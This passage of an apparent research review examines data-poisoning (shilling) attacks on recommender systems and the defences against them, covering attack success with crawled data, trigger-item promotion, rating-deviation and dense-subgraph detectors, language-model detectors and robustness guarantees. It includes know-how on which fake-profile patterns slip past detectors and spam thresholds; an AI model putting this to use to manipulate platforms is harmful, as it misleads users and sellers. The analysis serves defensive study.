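| Li and colleagues, 2016 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |
| Made for the neural network | 0.0099 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |

Without 70% of the data, the best attack lost only about a tenth of its gain. That tenth is four or five people out of 6,040, averaged over five targets, so the true loss could be somewhat larger or smaller. The factorisation attack lost about half its gain.

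The bandwagon attack's loss is more surprising, because the most popular films in a large sample should mostly be the most popular overall. But on data with star ratings, Huang and colleagues measured popularity by a film's average rating. With fewer ratings, more obscure films can reach a high average by luck. Using these films as fillers connects the fake users to very few real users, because hardly anyone has rated them. Measuring popularity by the number of ratings would probably have reduced the loss.

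A real attacker rarely gets a 30% sample and may have to collect data page by page. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues simulated this on seven data sets in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*. Their attacker starts at the target item's page, sees who rated it, visits some of those people's pages, sees what else they rated, and so on. Visiting the pages with the most ratings first revealed much more than visiting pages at random. For some people and items, the attacker could use the crawled data to identify up to 65% of the nearest neighbours on a medium-sized data set and up to 90% on a small one.

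Attacks built from this knowledge rarely succeeded. Aiolli and colleagues used the crawled data to build random, average and bandwagon attacks, as well as attacks with fake users copied from real ones, against a nearest-neighbour recommender with K = 40. All of these attacks failed on the larger data sets. None was effective on BookCrossing, a sparse set of book ratings, but the attacks worked on the small FilmTrust data with every crawling method except random visits. The attacks typically raised the target's predicted rating by about one star, but this usually did not lift the target into the top ten.

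These failures are limited evidence about what an attacker can do with partial data. The attacker stopped after visiting 0.5% of the users' and items' pages, which is about 50 pages on MovieLens 1M and 100 on BookCrossing. An attacker could collect far more from sites of that size, though 0.5% of a large platform would be many pages to crawl. The attacks were also old templates, most of which had failed on MovieLens in Chen and colleagues' tests even when the attacker knew every rating. No experiment here combines crawled data with an optimised attack such as UNAttack.

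Long profiles may also have weakened the attacks. Aiolli and colleagues set the number of fillers at 5% of the data set. If this means 5% of the catalogue, each fake user on BookCrossing rated about 880 books, while the average genuine user had rated 49. Profiles that long rarely have high cosine similarity to anyone else's.

### Promotion with a handful of accounts

*IndirectAD* argues that nobody could control 1% of a large platform's users, so it tries to promote a target item by controlling only 0.05% to 0.1% of them. It ties the target to a trigger item that is easier to promote.

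To find the trigger, the attacker takes each candidate item i in turn, makes one small optimisation step towards promoting it on the surrogate, and records how far the attack's loss falls:

ΔL(i) = loss before the step − loss after the step

The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger. The attacker then optimises the rest of each fake record to minimise

α × (loss for the target) + (1 − α) × (loss for the trigger)

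The standard setting, α = 0.5, weights the two goals equally. Changing this balance made little difference on Amazon book data, where values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 gave hit ratios between 0.95% and 1.04%.

The choice of trigger matters more. With ten fake users on the book data, the method above gave a hit ratio of 1.14% on WRMF, compared with 0.53% for a simpler rule that picks the item ranking highest with the intended audience relative to everyone else. An item that already appeals to the audience is apparently not always the easiest to push further. Testing only the 500 most popular books kept about 95% of the effect of testing the whole catalogue, so the long search in the table of measured costs is mostly unnecessary.

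The attack works better when the targeted users have similar records, as they did in the group that produced the 1.14% figure. When the attacker targeted a random third of all users, the figure fell to 0.40%, because no single trigger suited everyone. Most of the experiments promote fairly popular items, from the 75th to the 95th percentile of popularity. With randomly chosen users, items in the less popular half of the catalogue reached only 0.15%.

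Even the 1.14% was only about 12 people, or roughly one per account. In Fang and colleagues' transfer test, 51 accounts reached about 2,100 people, or 41 per account. The models and data differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast shows that WRMF is much harder to manipulate than a model that fits only known ratings.

*IndirectAD* also overstates what earlier attacks needed by putting the usual minimum at 1% of users. On their Amazon data, Chen and colleagues used 0.5%, or 12 accounts, and raised the hit ratio on a neighbourhood recommender from 0.4% to 9.1%.

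The size of the advantage over a direct attack is uncertain, because the paper reports two different sets of results for what appears to be the same experiment. Both use the book data, WRMF and a random audience:

| | First set, 10 fake users | Second set, 10 fake users | Second set, 5 fake users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct promotion | 0% | 0.31% | 0.15% |
| Promotion through a trigger | 0.40% | 0.74% | 0.19% |

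With ten accounts, the trigger helps in both sets, but in the second it roughly doubles the effect of an attack that already works. With five accounts, the trigger attack leads by 0.03 percentage points in the second set, less than the reported standard deviation of its result.

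## What traces the attacks leave and how well they are detected

False records stay in the data after an attack, so a site's operator can search for them. The signs to look for depend on the recommender, because the property that lets a fake user change its recommendations often also makes that user look odd.

### What each mechanism should leave behind

To influence a user-based neighbourhood method, a fake user has to resemble many genuine users, but this resemblance is a weak clue on its own. In the small data set, the fake user who chose A, B and T has an average cosine similarity of 0.46 to the five genuine users, while genuine user 2 averages 0.51 with the other four. Copies are easier to spot, because two fake users with the same row have a similarity of 1 and no two genuine users in the example have identical rows.

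An attack on an association-rule method changes how often pairs of items are visited together. In the earlier example, a target with 200 visits, none of them shared with the anchor, needed 23 fake co-visits to enter the anchor's list, after which 10% of its visits were shared with the anchor. The increase should also be sudden, since the attacker wants results before genuine visits dilute the fake ones.

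A random walk reaches the target through fillers, and an attack that keeps choosing the best fillers should produce a dense block of ratings in which the same accounts rated the same items. This block stands out more in some datasets than in others. If 51 fake users on the Amazon video data all rated the same ten fillers and the target, they would fill 561 cells that would hold half a rating at average density. Nine such users on MovieLens would fill 99 cells that would otherwise hold about six. But if the fake users pick their fillers at random, two of them on the Amazon data will almost always share only the target. A 5% random attack on those data worked nearly as well as the optimised one, so a search for dense blocks could miss an effective attack.

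A latent-factor attack should leave a group of correlated rows, because the attacker computes every fake user's ratings to move the same item's vector in a useful direction. This trace can also be faint. In the promotion attack that Li, Wang and colleagues published in 2016, the fillers keep their random starting values, so the fake users share little except the target.

| Family | Expected trace | What researchers have measured |
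|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | Rows very similar to many others | Similarity filters, tested on attacks against another kind of recommender |
| Association-rule | A burst of shared visits between an obscure item and its anchors | False clicks by organised groups on Taobao |
| Random walk | A dense block of accounts and items | Dense blocks on Taobao, but not in attacks computed for a random walk |
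| Latent-factor | A group of correlated rows | Correlation-based detectors, tested on attacks against LightGCN |

The link between each family and its trace is therefore mostly inferred. The experiments below test detectors on whatever attacks the researchers had available, and none directly compares the traces of the four families.

### Rating-deviation features

The oldest detectors look at the ratings themselves. A fake user gives the target the maximum whatever others think of it, and in a random attack the filler ratings ignore the quality of the items too. Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) measures this:

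RDMA(u) = (1/n(u)) × Σ |r(u, i) − r̄(i)| / o(i), over the items i that u rated

Here n(u) is the number of items u rated, r̄(i) is item i's mean rating and o(i) is its number of ratings. Dividing by o(i) gives more weight to disagreement about items with few ratings, which attackers often promote.

Suppose two fake users rate the same three fillers and the target. One follows the random attack and the other the average attack, which draws each filler rating from the item's own distribution:

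| Item | Number of ratings | Mean | Random attack: rating | Contribution | Average attack: rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler 1 | 20 | 4.6 | 3 | 0.080 | 5 | 0.020 |
| Filler 2 | 10 | 3.4 | 5 | 0.160 | 3 | 0.040 |
| Filler 3 | 5 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.400 | 2 | 0 |
| Target | 4 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.375 | 5 | 0.375 |
| RDMA | | | | 0.254 | | 0.109 |

Drawing each filler rating from the item's own distribution removes most of the fillers' contribution but doesn't change the target item's. It also keeps the fillers from agreeing too closely with other users' ratings, because a rating drawn this way differs from the item's mean by as much, on average, as a genuine one.

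Fang and colleagues combined RDMA with four related features in 2018. Two are variants of RDMA, one without the division by n(u) and one that divides by o(i)² to give obscure items even more weight. A third, mean variance, is the average squared difference between a user's ratings and the items' means. If ratings across a site have a standard deviation of 1.1 stars and the items' means have a standard deviation of 0.5, mean variance averages about 1.46 for random filler ratings and 0.96 for ratings drawn from each item's own distribution.

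The fourth feature, filler mean target difference, is the difference between the average of a user's top ratings and the average of all their other ratings. It would immediately expose the segment attack of Mobasher and colleagues, because that attack's five-star and one-star ratings produce the largest possible difference.

All five features need star ratings. When the data record just clicks or purchases, a detector can use only which items people chose and when.

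### A detector trained on the attack it had to find

Fang and colleagues tested these features with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a user according to the most similar users in its training set. They trained a separate classifier for each attack, using 150 genuine users and 150 fake users generated by that attack. They then removed every user the classifier flagged and recomputed the recommendations. "Graph attack" below refers to their own attack on random-walk recommenders, with random targets and lists of ten.

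| | MovieLens, 1% | MovieLens, 5% | Amazon video, 1% | Amazon video, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake users missed, random attack | 24% | 41% | 28% | 51% |
| Fake users missed, average attack | 23% | 41% | 29% | 55% |
| Fake users missed, graph attack | 39% | 42% | 22% | 50% |
| Genuine users flagged, graph attack | 4.7% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Hit ratio of graph attack, no detector | 0.0069 | 0.0168 | 0.0625 | 0.2966 |
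| Hit ratio of graph attack, with detector | 0.0024 | 0.0109 | 0.0197 | 0.1788 |

At 1%, the graph attack was harder to detect than the random attack on MovieLens but easier on the Amazon data, so optimising an attack does not consistently make it harder or easier to detect. The average attack was only slightly harder to detect than the random attack, although its filler ratings deviate less. One likely reason is that both attacks use random filler items, many of them obscure, and RDMA gives heavy weight to even ordinary disagreement about obscure items. A classifier trained separately for each attack can also adjust to smaller deviations.

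The detector missed a larger share of fake users as their number grew. Fang and colleagues suggest that more fake users show more diverse patterns. The formula for RDMA gives another reason. If a target has g genuine ratings with mean μ, and m fake users give it five stars, its contribution to each fake user's sum is

g × (5 − μ) / (g + m)²

If a target item has five genuine ratings averaging three stars and each fake user gives it five stars, the gap between a fake rating and the item's mean, divided by the item's number of ratings, is 0.278 with one fake user, 0.044 with ten and 0.003 with fifty. Each fake user raises both the mean and the number of ratings, which makes the other fake users' ratings look more normal.

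Even so, removing the flagged users weakened every attack. With 5% fake users on the Amazon data, half escaped detection, leaving about 127. They achieved a hit ratio of 0.1788, close to the 0.1828 that the same attack achieved with 3% fake users and no detector. The detector therefore had roughly the same effect as starting with fewer fake users, and the target still reached more than one user in six. The result would probably be worse on a real site, because the operator would not have 150 examples of the attack to train on.

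### How much damage does imitation cost?

Li and colleagues approached the question from the attacker's side in 2016. Their gradient ascent picks the items for each fake user at random, whereas genuine users concentrate on popular ones. They therefore built a second version that weighs damage against resemblance. It treats a set of fake ratings w as more probable the more it resembles normal behaviour and the better it serves the attacker's goal:

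probability of w ∝ exp(−Σ (w(f, j) − ξ(j))² / 2σ(j)² + β × goal)

The sum runs over fake users f and items j. Among normal users, item j's column has mean ξ(j) and variance σ(j)². A smaller β keeps the fake users closer to normal behaviour but weakens the attack.

The method draws fake ratings from this distribution by repeatedly stepping towards higher probability and adding random noise. For each fake user, it then keeps only the ratings with the largest absolute values, up to the number allowed. Li and colleagues compute each item's mean over all users, including those who did not rate it, so a rarely rated film has a mean and variance near zero. Ratings for such films are rarely among the largest, so the fake users tend to rate popular films.

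Li and colleagues measured how closely the fake users resembled normal ones with a paired t-test on which items each group had rated. The test distinguished the original attack's fake users from normal users at the 5% level. For the imitating version with β set to 0.6, the p-value was about 0.7, which gives no evidence of a difference. As mentioned earlier, imitation slightly reduced the prediction error the attack caused, but the paper shows this only on charts, so the exact reduction is unclear.

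The paired t-test is much weaker than a real detector because it only checks whether an average difference is zero. If it compares how often each group rated each item, an excess on some items can cancel a shortfall on others, so two quite different patterns can pass. It also does not measure whether the fake users resemble one another. Li and colleagues suggest that a defender look for unusual correlations within the data, which the t-test does not examine.

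### Searching for correlated rows

Unsupervised detectors need no labelled examples. A common one, PCA-VarSelect, uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a data set. It treats each user as a variable and measures how much each contributes to the leading directions. Genuine users share broad tastes, so they should contribute more than fake users with random fillers. The method flags the users who contribute least.

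Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, compared this method with several others on six attacks against LightGCN, with an attack size of 1%. Two attacks used the random and bandwagon templates, and the other four, including CLeaR, used machine learning. Each cell gives the share of fake users caught, then the share of genuine users wrongly flagged, averaged over the six attacks. MIND is a record of news reading, and the clothing data come from Amazon.

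| Detector | MovieLens 1M | MIND | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21% / 17% | 34% / 44% | 26% / 32% |
| GAGE (graph) | 40% / 25% | 83% / 5% | 89% / 6% |
| DGA-MFCA (graph) | 59% / 10% | 81% / 17% | 65% / 8% |
| CBS (spreads suspicion between users and items) | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| Llama-3-70B (language model) | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield (language model) | 100% / 0.1% | 99% / 0.2% | 100% / 0.5% |

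On MIND, PCA-VarSelect flagged a larger share of genuine users than of fake ones. On MovieLens, it caught 53% of the random attack's fake users and 75% of the bandwagon attack's, but none from the four learned attacks. The learned attacks' filler items probably fit genuine users' tastes better, which would remove the trace the method relies on.

Detection rates vary widely between attacks and data sets, which the averages don't show. GAGE, which clusters users by their position in a graph, caught every fake user from the bandwagon attack on MovieLens but none from the random attack. DGA-MFCA, which looks for accounts acting together, caught every fake user from the random attack on MovieLens but none on MIND. A good result on one attack or data set is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

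### Searching for dense groups

Dense-subgraph methods look for groups of accounts that chose the same items, rather than examining individual rows. The strictest pattern is a biclique, in which every account in a group is linked to every item in a set. A near-biclique allows some missing links. The (α, β)-core is the largest part of the network in which every account is linked to at least α items and every item is linked to at least β accounts. A program can find it by repeatedly deleting the accounts and items that have too few links.

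With two fake users in the small data set, the (3, 2)-core consists of those two users and the items A, B and T. User 2 also chose three items, but no other user with three items chose C, so C drops out and user 2 is left with only two. Without the attack, the (3, 2)-core is empty. With a lower threshold, the method would flag genuine users, because users 1, 2 and 3 form a (2, 2)-core with A, B and C even before the attack.

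Yu and colleagues used these cores in 2023 to find fraud on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. They observed that fraudsters work in communities, create many false links in a short time, and form tightly connected groups with the products they target. Their system records which cores each customer and product belongs to over a range of α and β, rather than treating membership of any single core as proof. It then adds purchase counts and other attributes, groups customers into communities, and trains a graph neural network on labelled cases.

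The system detects the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, in which false clicks tie a poor product to popular ones, by classifying individual clicks instead of accounts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was at least 13.83% higher than that of existing methods for this attack and at least 3.09% higher for groups that post false ratings. According to Yu and colleagues, the earlier detector for the coattails attack, which searched for near-bicliques, needed manual adjustment and ignored attributes.

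### Evidence from operating platforms

The Taobao results matter because they concern real fraud. Li and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that they could detect the coattails attack quickly and effectively in real e-commerce data. The fraud they describe matches the trace expected from an attack on item pairs.

Alibaba has also published simpler rules, which it used to filter the click records behind a graph of related products (*Billion-scale Commodity Embedding for E-commerce Recommendation in Alibaba*, 2018). It considered a user very likely to be a spam user if they bought 1,000 items or clicked more than 3,500 times in under three months. The click limit averages about 39 clicks a day. One account injecting co-visits at the rate Yang and Gong used on YouTube would pass it within 12 hours. Fake users with eleven records each, as in many of the experiments, would stay far below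 it.

The largest reported test is of ATF, an anti-fraud system described in *Online E-Commerce Fraud*. On two data sets with tens of millions of users and items, its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of fraud caught) both exceeded 0.97. Its accuracy on Taobao was 98.16%, but accuracy is less informative when fraud is rare. If 1% of cases are fraudulent, a system that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. ATF covers e-commerce fraud in general, so its results do not show how well it would detect a small attack on a recommender.

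A further problem on real platforms is that nobody knows all the fraudsters. *Discovering shilling groups in a real e-commerce platform* used principal components to rank groups of Amazon.cn users by how suspicious their behaviour was. Such a ranking can turn up convincing cases but cannot show how many the method missed. In 2020, *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics*, which builds graphs of items that people visit or rate together, also named the scarcity of practical evidence from real data as an obstacle. Platforms have labels for the kind of fraud they catch, so published recall probably overstates the share of all fraud they find.

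### Attacks that the detector has not seen

Unlike the older detectors, *SemanticShield* considers what the items are. A first stage that takes little compute selects users who are very similar to another user or who chose an unusually large share of unpopular items. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions of the items each of these users chose and assesses whether a real person would plausibly have chosen them together. A fake user's fillers may make no sense as one person's taste even if they are mathematically well chosen.

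Llama-3-70B did this without special training. Li, Zhou and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by rewarding correct verdicts on fake users from all six attacks and an equal number of genuine users. Its near-perfect results in the table are therefore for attacks it had trained on. They also tested it on two that it had not seen, GOAT and FedRecAttack:

| | MovieLens 1M | MIND | Clothing |
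|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT: fake users caught | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| FedRecAttack: fake users caught | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Genuine users flagged, either attack | 0.1% | 0.2–0.3% | 0.5% |

This is the best evidence here that a detector can work on unfamiliar attacks, but it comes from the detector's own developers. The rates in both tables are nearly all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that each test had about 60 fake users. A detector that catches all 60 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 5%. The new attacks also came from the same three data sets as the training examples, so the test does not show that the model would work on a new site.

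The paper also does not show how far detection reduced the target's exposure. Li, Zhou and colleagues measured how well the recommender predicted items that people really chose, and the attacks had barely changed this score. On MovieLens, it was 34.65% on clean data, 34.34% under attack and 34.50% after the detector had removed the users it flagged.

Attackers can adapt to detectors that read item descriptions, as they did to detectors that use rating-based features. Recent papers claim that their attacks are harder to detect. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes an attack that generates fake users with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, and adds a term that makes them more varied. The paper reports stronger promotion and lower detectability than earlier attacks on three data sets and five recommenders. In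 *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Vo and Nguyen (2026) use a coordinating program that assigns changing roles to a group of software agents. They report that the attack makes representative detectors less effective, and conclude that defences may have to deal with adaptive campaigns as well as isolated fake profiles.

The third, *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, adds written reviews to the fake ratings. It calls existing detectors inadequate because most of them use only ratings, but its evidence is indirect. One test plots fake and real users and finds that they overlap, but the plot comes from the attack's own built-in detector, which the attack had trained its fake users to evade. The other test shows that the reviews read more naturally than those of an earlier attack. Neither test gives the error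 rate of an independent detector.

### The cost of false alarms

Fake users are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more wrong alarms than right ones. If a detector catches a share d of the fake users and flags a share f of the genuine ones, and the attack size is a, then

share of flagged users who are fake = a × d / (a × d + f)

The table applies this to the measured rates at an attack size of 1% and at 0.05%, the smaller size studied in *IndirectAD*. The last column assumes the rates stay the same in a smaller attack, which no experiment here has tested.

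| Detector and data | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Fake share of flagged users, 1% attack | Fake share, 0.05% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating features, Amazon video | 78% | 7.3% | 10% | 0.5% |
| CBS, MovieLens 1M | 95% | 1.6% | 37% | 3% |
| SemanticShield, Clothing | 99.7% | 0.51% | 66% | 9% |
| SemanticShield, MovieLens 1M | 100% | 0.07% | 93% | 42% |

In the test on the Amazon video data, the detector of Fang and colleagues removed about 40 fake users and 370 genuine ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a site with a million users would wrongly flag 73,000 people, whether or not anyone was attacking it. Fang and colleagues propose showing flagged users popular items instead of personal recommendations, so that they keep their access to the site. Half of the users in the training set were fake, which may have made the problem worse, because a classifier trained on it would not learn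 that fake users are rare.

These mistakes probably fall most often on genuine users with unusual tastes, because RDMA gives extra weight to obscure items and the first stage of SemanticShield selects people who choose many of them. Removing those users also removes evidence in favour of the items they like. In the experiments of Fang and colleagues, switching on the detector when there was no attack lowered the target items' average hit ratio from 0.0019 to 0.0008 on the Amazon data and from 0.0022 to zero on MovieLens, a loss of only a few people per item.

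When a system classifies individual clicks, as on Taobao, it can delete the suspicious ones instead of whole accounts. Each mistake then removes only one record from a real user's history.

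## Choosing and hardening a recommender

Deleting suspicious accounts removes the influence of some genuine users and leaves the recommender as easy to manipulate as before. An operator can also choose or change the algorithm so that the remaining false records do less harm.

### A limit on total distortion

Van Roy and Yan, in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009), asked how far fake users can shift a recommender's predictions if the attacker may give them any ratings at all. (A journal version, *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, followed.) In their model, a new user rates items one at a time, and the recommender predicts each rating before the user gives it. Let p be the prediction from the genuine data alone and q the prediction from the genuine and fake data together. Both are probability distributions over the possible ratings. The Kullback–Leibler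 divergence measures the gap between them:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)), over the possible ratings s

The distortion is this gap averaged over the first n predictions and over hypothetical users whose ratings follow the model learned from genuine data.

Their main result concerns linear methods. A method is linear if the distribution it learns from two sets of rows is the average of the distributions it would learn from each set, weighted by the number of rows. If fake rows make up a share r of the data, every linear method satisfies

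distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Here r is a share of all rows, so r = 10% corresponds to an attack size of 11.1%.

The limit follows from the definition of linearity, under which genuine rows keep a weight of 1 − r in the average. The poisoned probability of any sequence of ratings is therefore at least 1 − r times the clean probability, so the logarithm of the ratio of clean to poisoned probability is at most ln(1/(1 − r)). The divergences of the separate predictions add up to the divergence for the whole sequence, so their total has the same limit however many items the user rates. Intuitively, each new rating adds evidence about which part of the data resembles this user.

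A second formula puts the result in more familiar units. On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in the predicted rating is at most

√[(1/2n) × ln(1/(1 − r))]

With r = 10% and n = 22, this limit is just under 0.05. On a site where people only like or dislike items, the share of correct predictions cannot fall by more than this much, so a system that is right 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time. Van Roy and Yan conclude that a site could ask new users for 21 ratings before recommending anything. But the limit applies to the average over the first 22 predictions, and most of the distortion could fall on the last of them, so it does not strictly protect the recommendations made after those 21 ratings.

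### Why nearest neighbours have no such limit

Van Roy and Yan show with a counterexample that a user-based neighbourhood method can stay distorted no matter how many items a user rates. The counterexample works with as few as four items. All genuine users like items 1 and 3 and dislike items 2 and 4. One has rated everything, one only items 1 and 2, one only items 3 and 4, and one nothing. For each genuine user, the attacker adds a fake user with the same ratings and fills in any missing ratings with the opposite of genuine users' preferences.

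A new user likes item 1 and dislikes item 2, and the recommender has to predict the user's rating of item 3. Three rows agree with the user on both items and include a rating of item 3. They belong to the genuine user who rated everything, that user's fake copy, and the fake copy of the user who rated items 1 and 2. The first two like item 3 and the last dislikes it, so the method predicts 2/3 instead of 1.

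With more items, the same error recurs at every other prediction because the fake rows remain as similar to the user as the best genuine ones, so the root-mean-square change stays at 0.236. Under the same attack, the limit for a linear method falls below this after seven ratings and reaches 0.093 after 40. The example proves that the guarantee fails for neighbourhood methods, but it needs as many fake users as genuine ones, so it does not prove that a small attack would have this effect.

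### The test on Netflix ratings

In an experiment, Van Roy and Yan used 4,000 Netflix users' ratings of 500 films as genuine data and another 1,000 users for testing. They added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake users, making r 10%, 30% or 50%. Each fake user gave top ratings to 250 of the films and rated others as in an average attack.

One of the three recommenders was a neighbourhood method with K = 10. Another, kernel density estimation, is linear. It resembles a neighbourhood method with no cutoff, in which every row counts but loses weight quickly when its ratings differ from the user's. With the experiment's settings, each of the user's ratings multiplies a row's weight by about 0.7 to 0.8 if the row has the same rating, by about 0.13 to 0.15 if it is one star off, and by 0.2 if it is blank. The third recommender, naive Bayes, sorts users into hidden types and becomes linear only as the data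 grow.

Naive Bayes and kernel density estimation both stayed within the theoretical limit at every attack size, while the neighbourhood method far exceeded it. For users with few ratings, naive Bayes was about as easy to distort as the neighbourhood method, and kernel density estimation did better. Van Roy and Yan attribute kernel density estimation's advantage to its use of missing ratings. In their illustration, half of the genuine users like everything and half have rated nothing. The attacker adds an equal number of fake users, half of whom dislike everything and half of whom have rated nothing. The neighbourhood method's first prediction falls from 1 to 1/2. Kernel density estimation's starts near 3/4, because the users without ratings pull it towards the middle, and falls to 1/2. Missing ratings limit how far predictions move here, much as they do in WRMF.

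For users with many ratings, the two more resistant methods had smaller prediction errors than the neighbourhood method, and naive Bayes had the smallest. But Van Roy and Yan describe all three as reasonable rather than competitive. Netflix's own system had a root-mean-square error of 0.238 on this scale, or 0.95 stars. The test therefore does not show how much accuracy an operator would lose by switching from a well-tuned factorisation model to a resistant method.

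### One target item, and matrix factorisation

The attacker in this test promotes half the catalogue, but most sellers want to promote one item. Van Roy and Yan say that no guarantee about individual items follows from their averages. Their theorem does imply a weak guarantee, because the distortion of one item cannot exceed the limit on the total. With r = 1%, the root-mean-square change in a target's predicted rating, taken over all users, is at most 0.071, or 0.28 stars on a five-star scale. With r = 10%, it is at most 0.92 stars. This limit does not shrink as people rate more items, unlike the limit on the average.

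If an item was just below the cutoff, a shift of 0.28 stars is enough to put it on many lists. A small shift across all users can also hide a large shift in a small group. Suppose that 40 of the 4,000 genuine users have given five stars to the same five horror films but have not rated an obscure target. The attacker adds 40 fake users who copy those five ratings and give the target five stars. For another fan with the same ratings, kernel density estimation gives each of these 80 rows about 1,100 times the weight of a blank row. If only the 80 rows counted, the target's predicted rating for that fan would rise from 3.0 stars to 3.9. This is consistent with the theorem because such fans are only about 1% of users. A segment attack may therefore work on a linear method too, though Van Roy and Yan did not test one.

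The theorem allows for optimised attacks, since it assumes the attacker may know every genuine rating and the algorithm. But it doesn't cover matrix factorisation, which is not linear. Factorisation fits one set of vectors to all the rows together, so it cannot ignore the fake rows when they don't match a user's history. In the earlier one-number example, the number an obscure item got from two fake ratings is used for everyone, whether they have rated five items or five hundred. The large gains that Fang, Gong and Liu achieved with 1% fake users show how much this can help an attacker.

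### Clusters and user types

Before this theory appeared, several researchers had found that recommenders were harder to manipulate if they summarised users instead of comparing them one by one. Van Roy and Yan cite three papers from 2006 to 2008 that tested models based on probabilistic user types or principal components, and they describe these models as relatively robust.

The protection comes from dilution. Ten fake users can fill half of a neighbourhood of 20. If the recommender sorts users into groups of 200 and predicts from group averages, ten fake users make up about 5% of a group. The dilution can disappear for an obscure target, because a group's average rating of an item usually includes only the members who rated it. If two genuine members each give the target two stars and ten fake members each give it five, the average is 4.5, however many other members the group has.

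In *Effective Diverse and Obfuscated Attacks on Model-Based Recommender Systems* (RecSys 2009), Cheng and Hurley argued that these models had looked robust only because nobody had designed an attack for them. They described an attack on models that cluster users. Standard attacks use highly correlated fake users, but this one uses fake users with low similarity to one another, which also made them easy to hide from detectors based on principal components. In a separate paper, Cheng and Hurley (2009) designed attacks for recommenders based on factor analysis and on k-means, a standard way of dividing users into groups, and reported that these attacks outperformed the traditional ones.

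The naive Bayes model in the Netflix test belongs to this family, and Van Roy and Yan prove a version of their limit for it. The proof assumes that the genuine and the fake rows are each independent random draws from a fixed distribution, and that every rating is equally likely to be missing. Real people choose which films to watch and rate, so some ratings are more likely to be missing than others. An attack such as UNAttack takes the previous fake users into account when it computes each new one, so its rows are not independent draws. The average attack in the Netflix test was much closer to the proof's assumptions because its fake users were random draws.

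### Factorisation that discounts outlying ratings

Cheng and Hurley (2010), in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization*, changed how the factorisation model is fitted. Ordinary factorisation minimises the sum of all squared errors, so a few ratings far from the prediction can change a vector substantially. Least trimmed squares leaves out a fixed share of the ratings, those with the largest errors, and fits the vectors to the rest.

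The method assumes that fake ratings are the ones that fit badly. The one-number example, with genuine ratings of −1 and fake ones of +2, shows when this is true. The last column gives the number of ratings the trimmed version leaves out.

| Genuine ratings | Fake ratings | Ordinary fit | Trimmed fit | Ratings left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | −0.93 | −0.99 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.75 | +1.33 | 1 |

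Trimming removes the ratings with the largest errors. If the target has 100 genuine ratings and two fake ones, trimming removes both fakes, which were doing little harm. If it has only one genuine rating, the two fakes agree with each other, so the genuine rating has the largest error and trimming removes it, which helps the attacker. The same would happen in a 1% attack on the Amazon video data, where the target's false ratings far outnumber its genuine ones. A model already fitted to the false ratings will have only small errors on them, so trimming will tend to keep them.

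M-estimators are an alternative that reduces the weight of large errors without dropping any ratings. They have the same difficulty with items that have few genuine ratings. They can improve the quality of recommendations but have done little to make them more stable. Both approaches also reduce the influence of real people whose tastes the model fits poorly.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares the model for shifts in its vectors, whatever causes them. It minimises

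loss(θ) + λ × max loss(θ + Δ), over all shifts Δ of length at most ε

where θ is the set of user and item vectors. At each training step, the method finds the small shift that would damage the model's rankings most, then adjusts the vectors so that the rankings survive it. In effect, the items a person likes have to outscore the others by a margin.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) gives a theoretical case for this, finding that adversarial training can reach a lower recommendation error than ordinary training after the same number of passes through the data, whether the data are clean or poisoned. It also proposes a separate ε for each user, based on the size of the user's vector. Too large an ε still reduces accuracy, because the model then has to withstand shifts as big as the real differences between items and can no longer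 learn those differences.

Recommendation error is an average over what people really like, so, like Van Roy and Yan's measure, it can stay low while one target rises in the rankings. In the one-number example, two fake ratings move an item with 100 genuine ratings by 0.06 and an item with one genuine rating by 1.25. Training with an ε of 0.1 would prepare the model for the first shift but not the second. The method should therefore be better at protecting established items than at keeping obscure targets off recommendation lists.

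Graph neural networks are also harder to protect, because a fake user adds links to the graph as well as shifting vectors. Training that perturbs only the vectors does not prepare the model for these new links. Noise that isn't aimed at the model's weak points can't replace adversarial training either. SimGCL's random noise, for example, left unpopular targets more exposed than they were under plain LightGCN.

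Attackers can use the same technique, as Xie and colleagues did when they altered their surrogate model to weaken the attack.

### Guarantees by voting

A certified method comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change its output by more than a stated amount. PORE (2023) trains many recommenders, each on a random sample of the users, and recommends the items that get the most votes from them. This voting makes it possible to prove, for a given number of fake users, that at least a certain number of the items a person would have seen without the attack will stay on their list.

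The guarantee depends on samples that happen to contain no fake user. A simplified calculation shows how large it can be. Let c be the share of samples without a fake user, and suppose that the attacker completely controls all the others. An item that had a share v of the votes before the attack keeps at least c × v. A target that had no votes gains at most 1 − c. The item therefore stays ahead as long as c × v > 1 − c. For the 943 genuine users of MovieLens 100K, the number of fake users this allows is:

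| Item's share of votes before the attack | Samples of 20 users | Samples of 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 | 4 |
| 30% | 12 | 2 |
| 10% | 4 | 0 |

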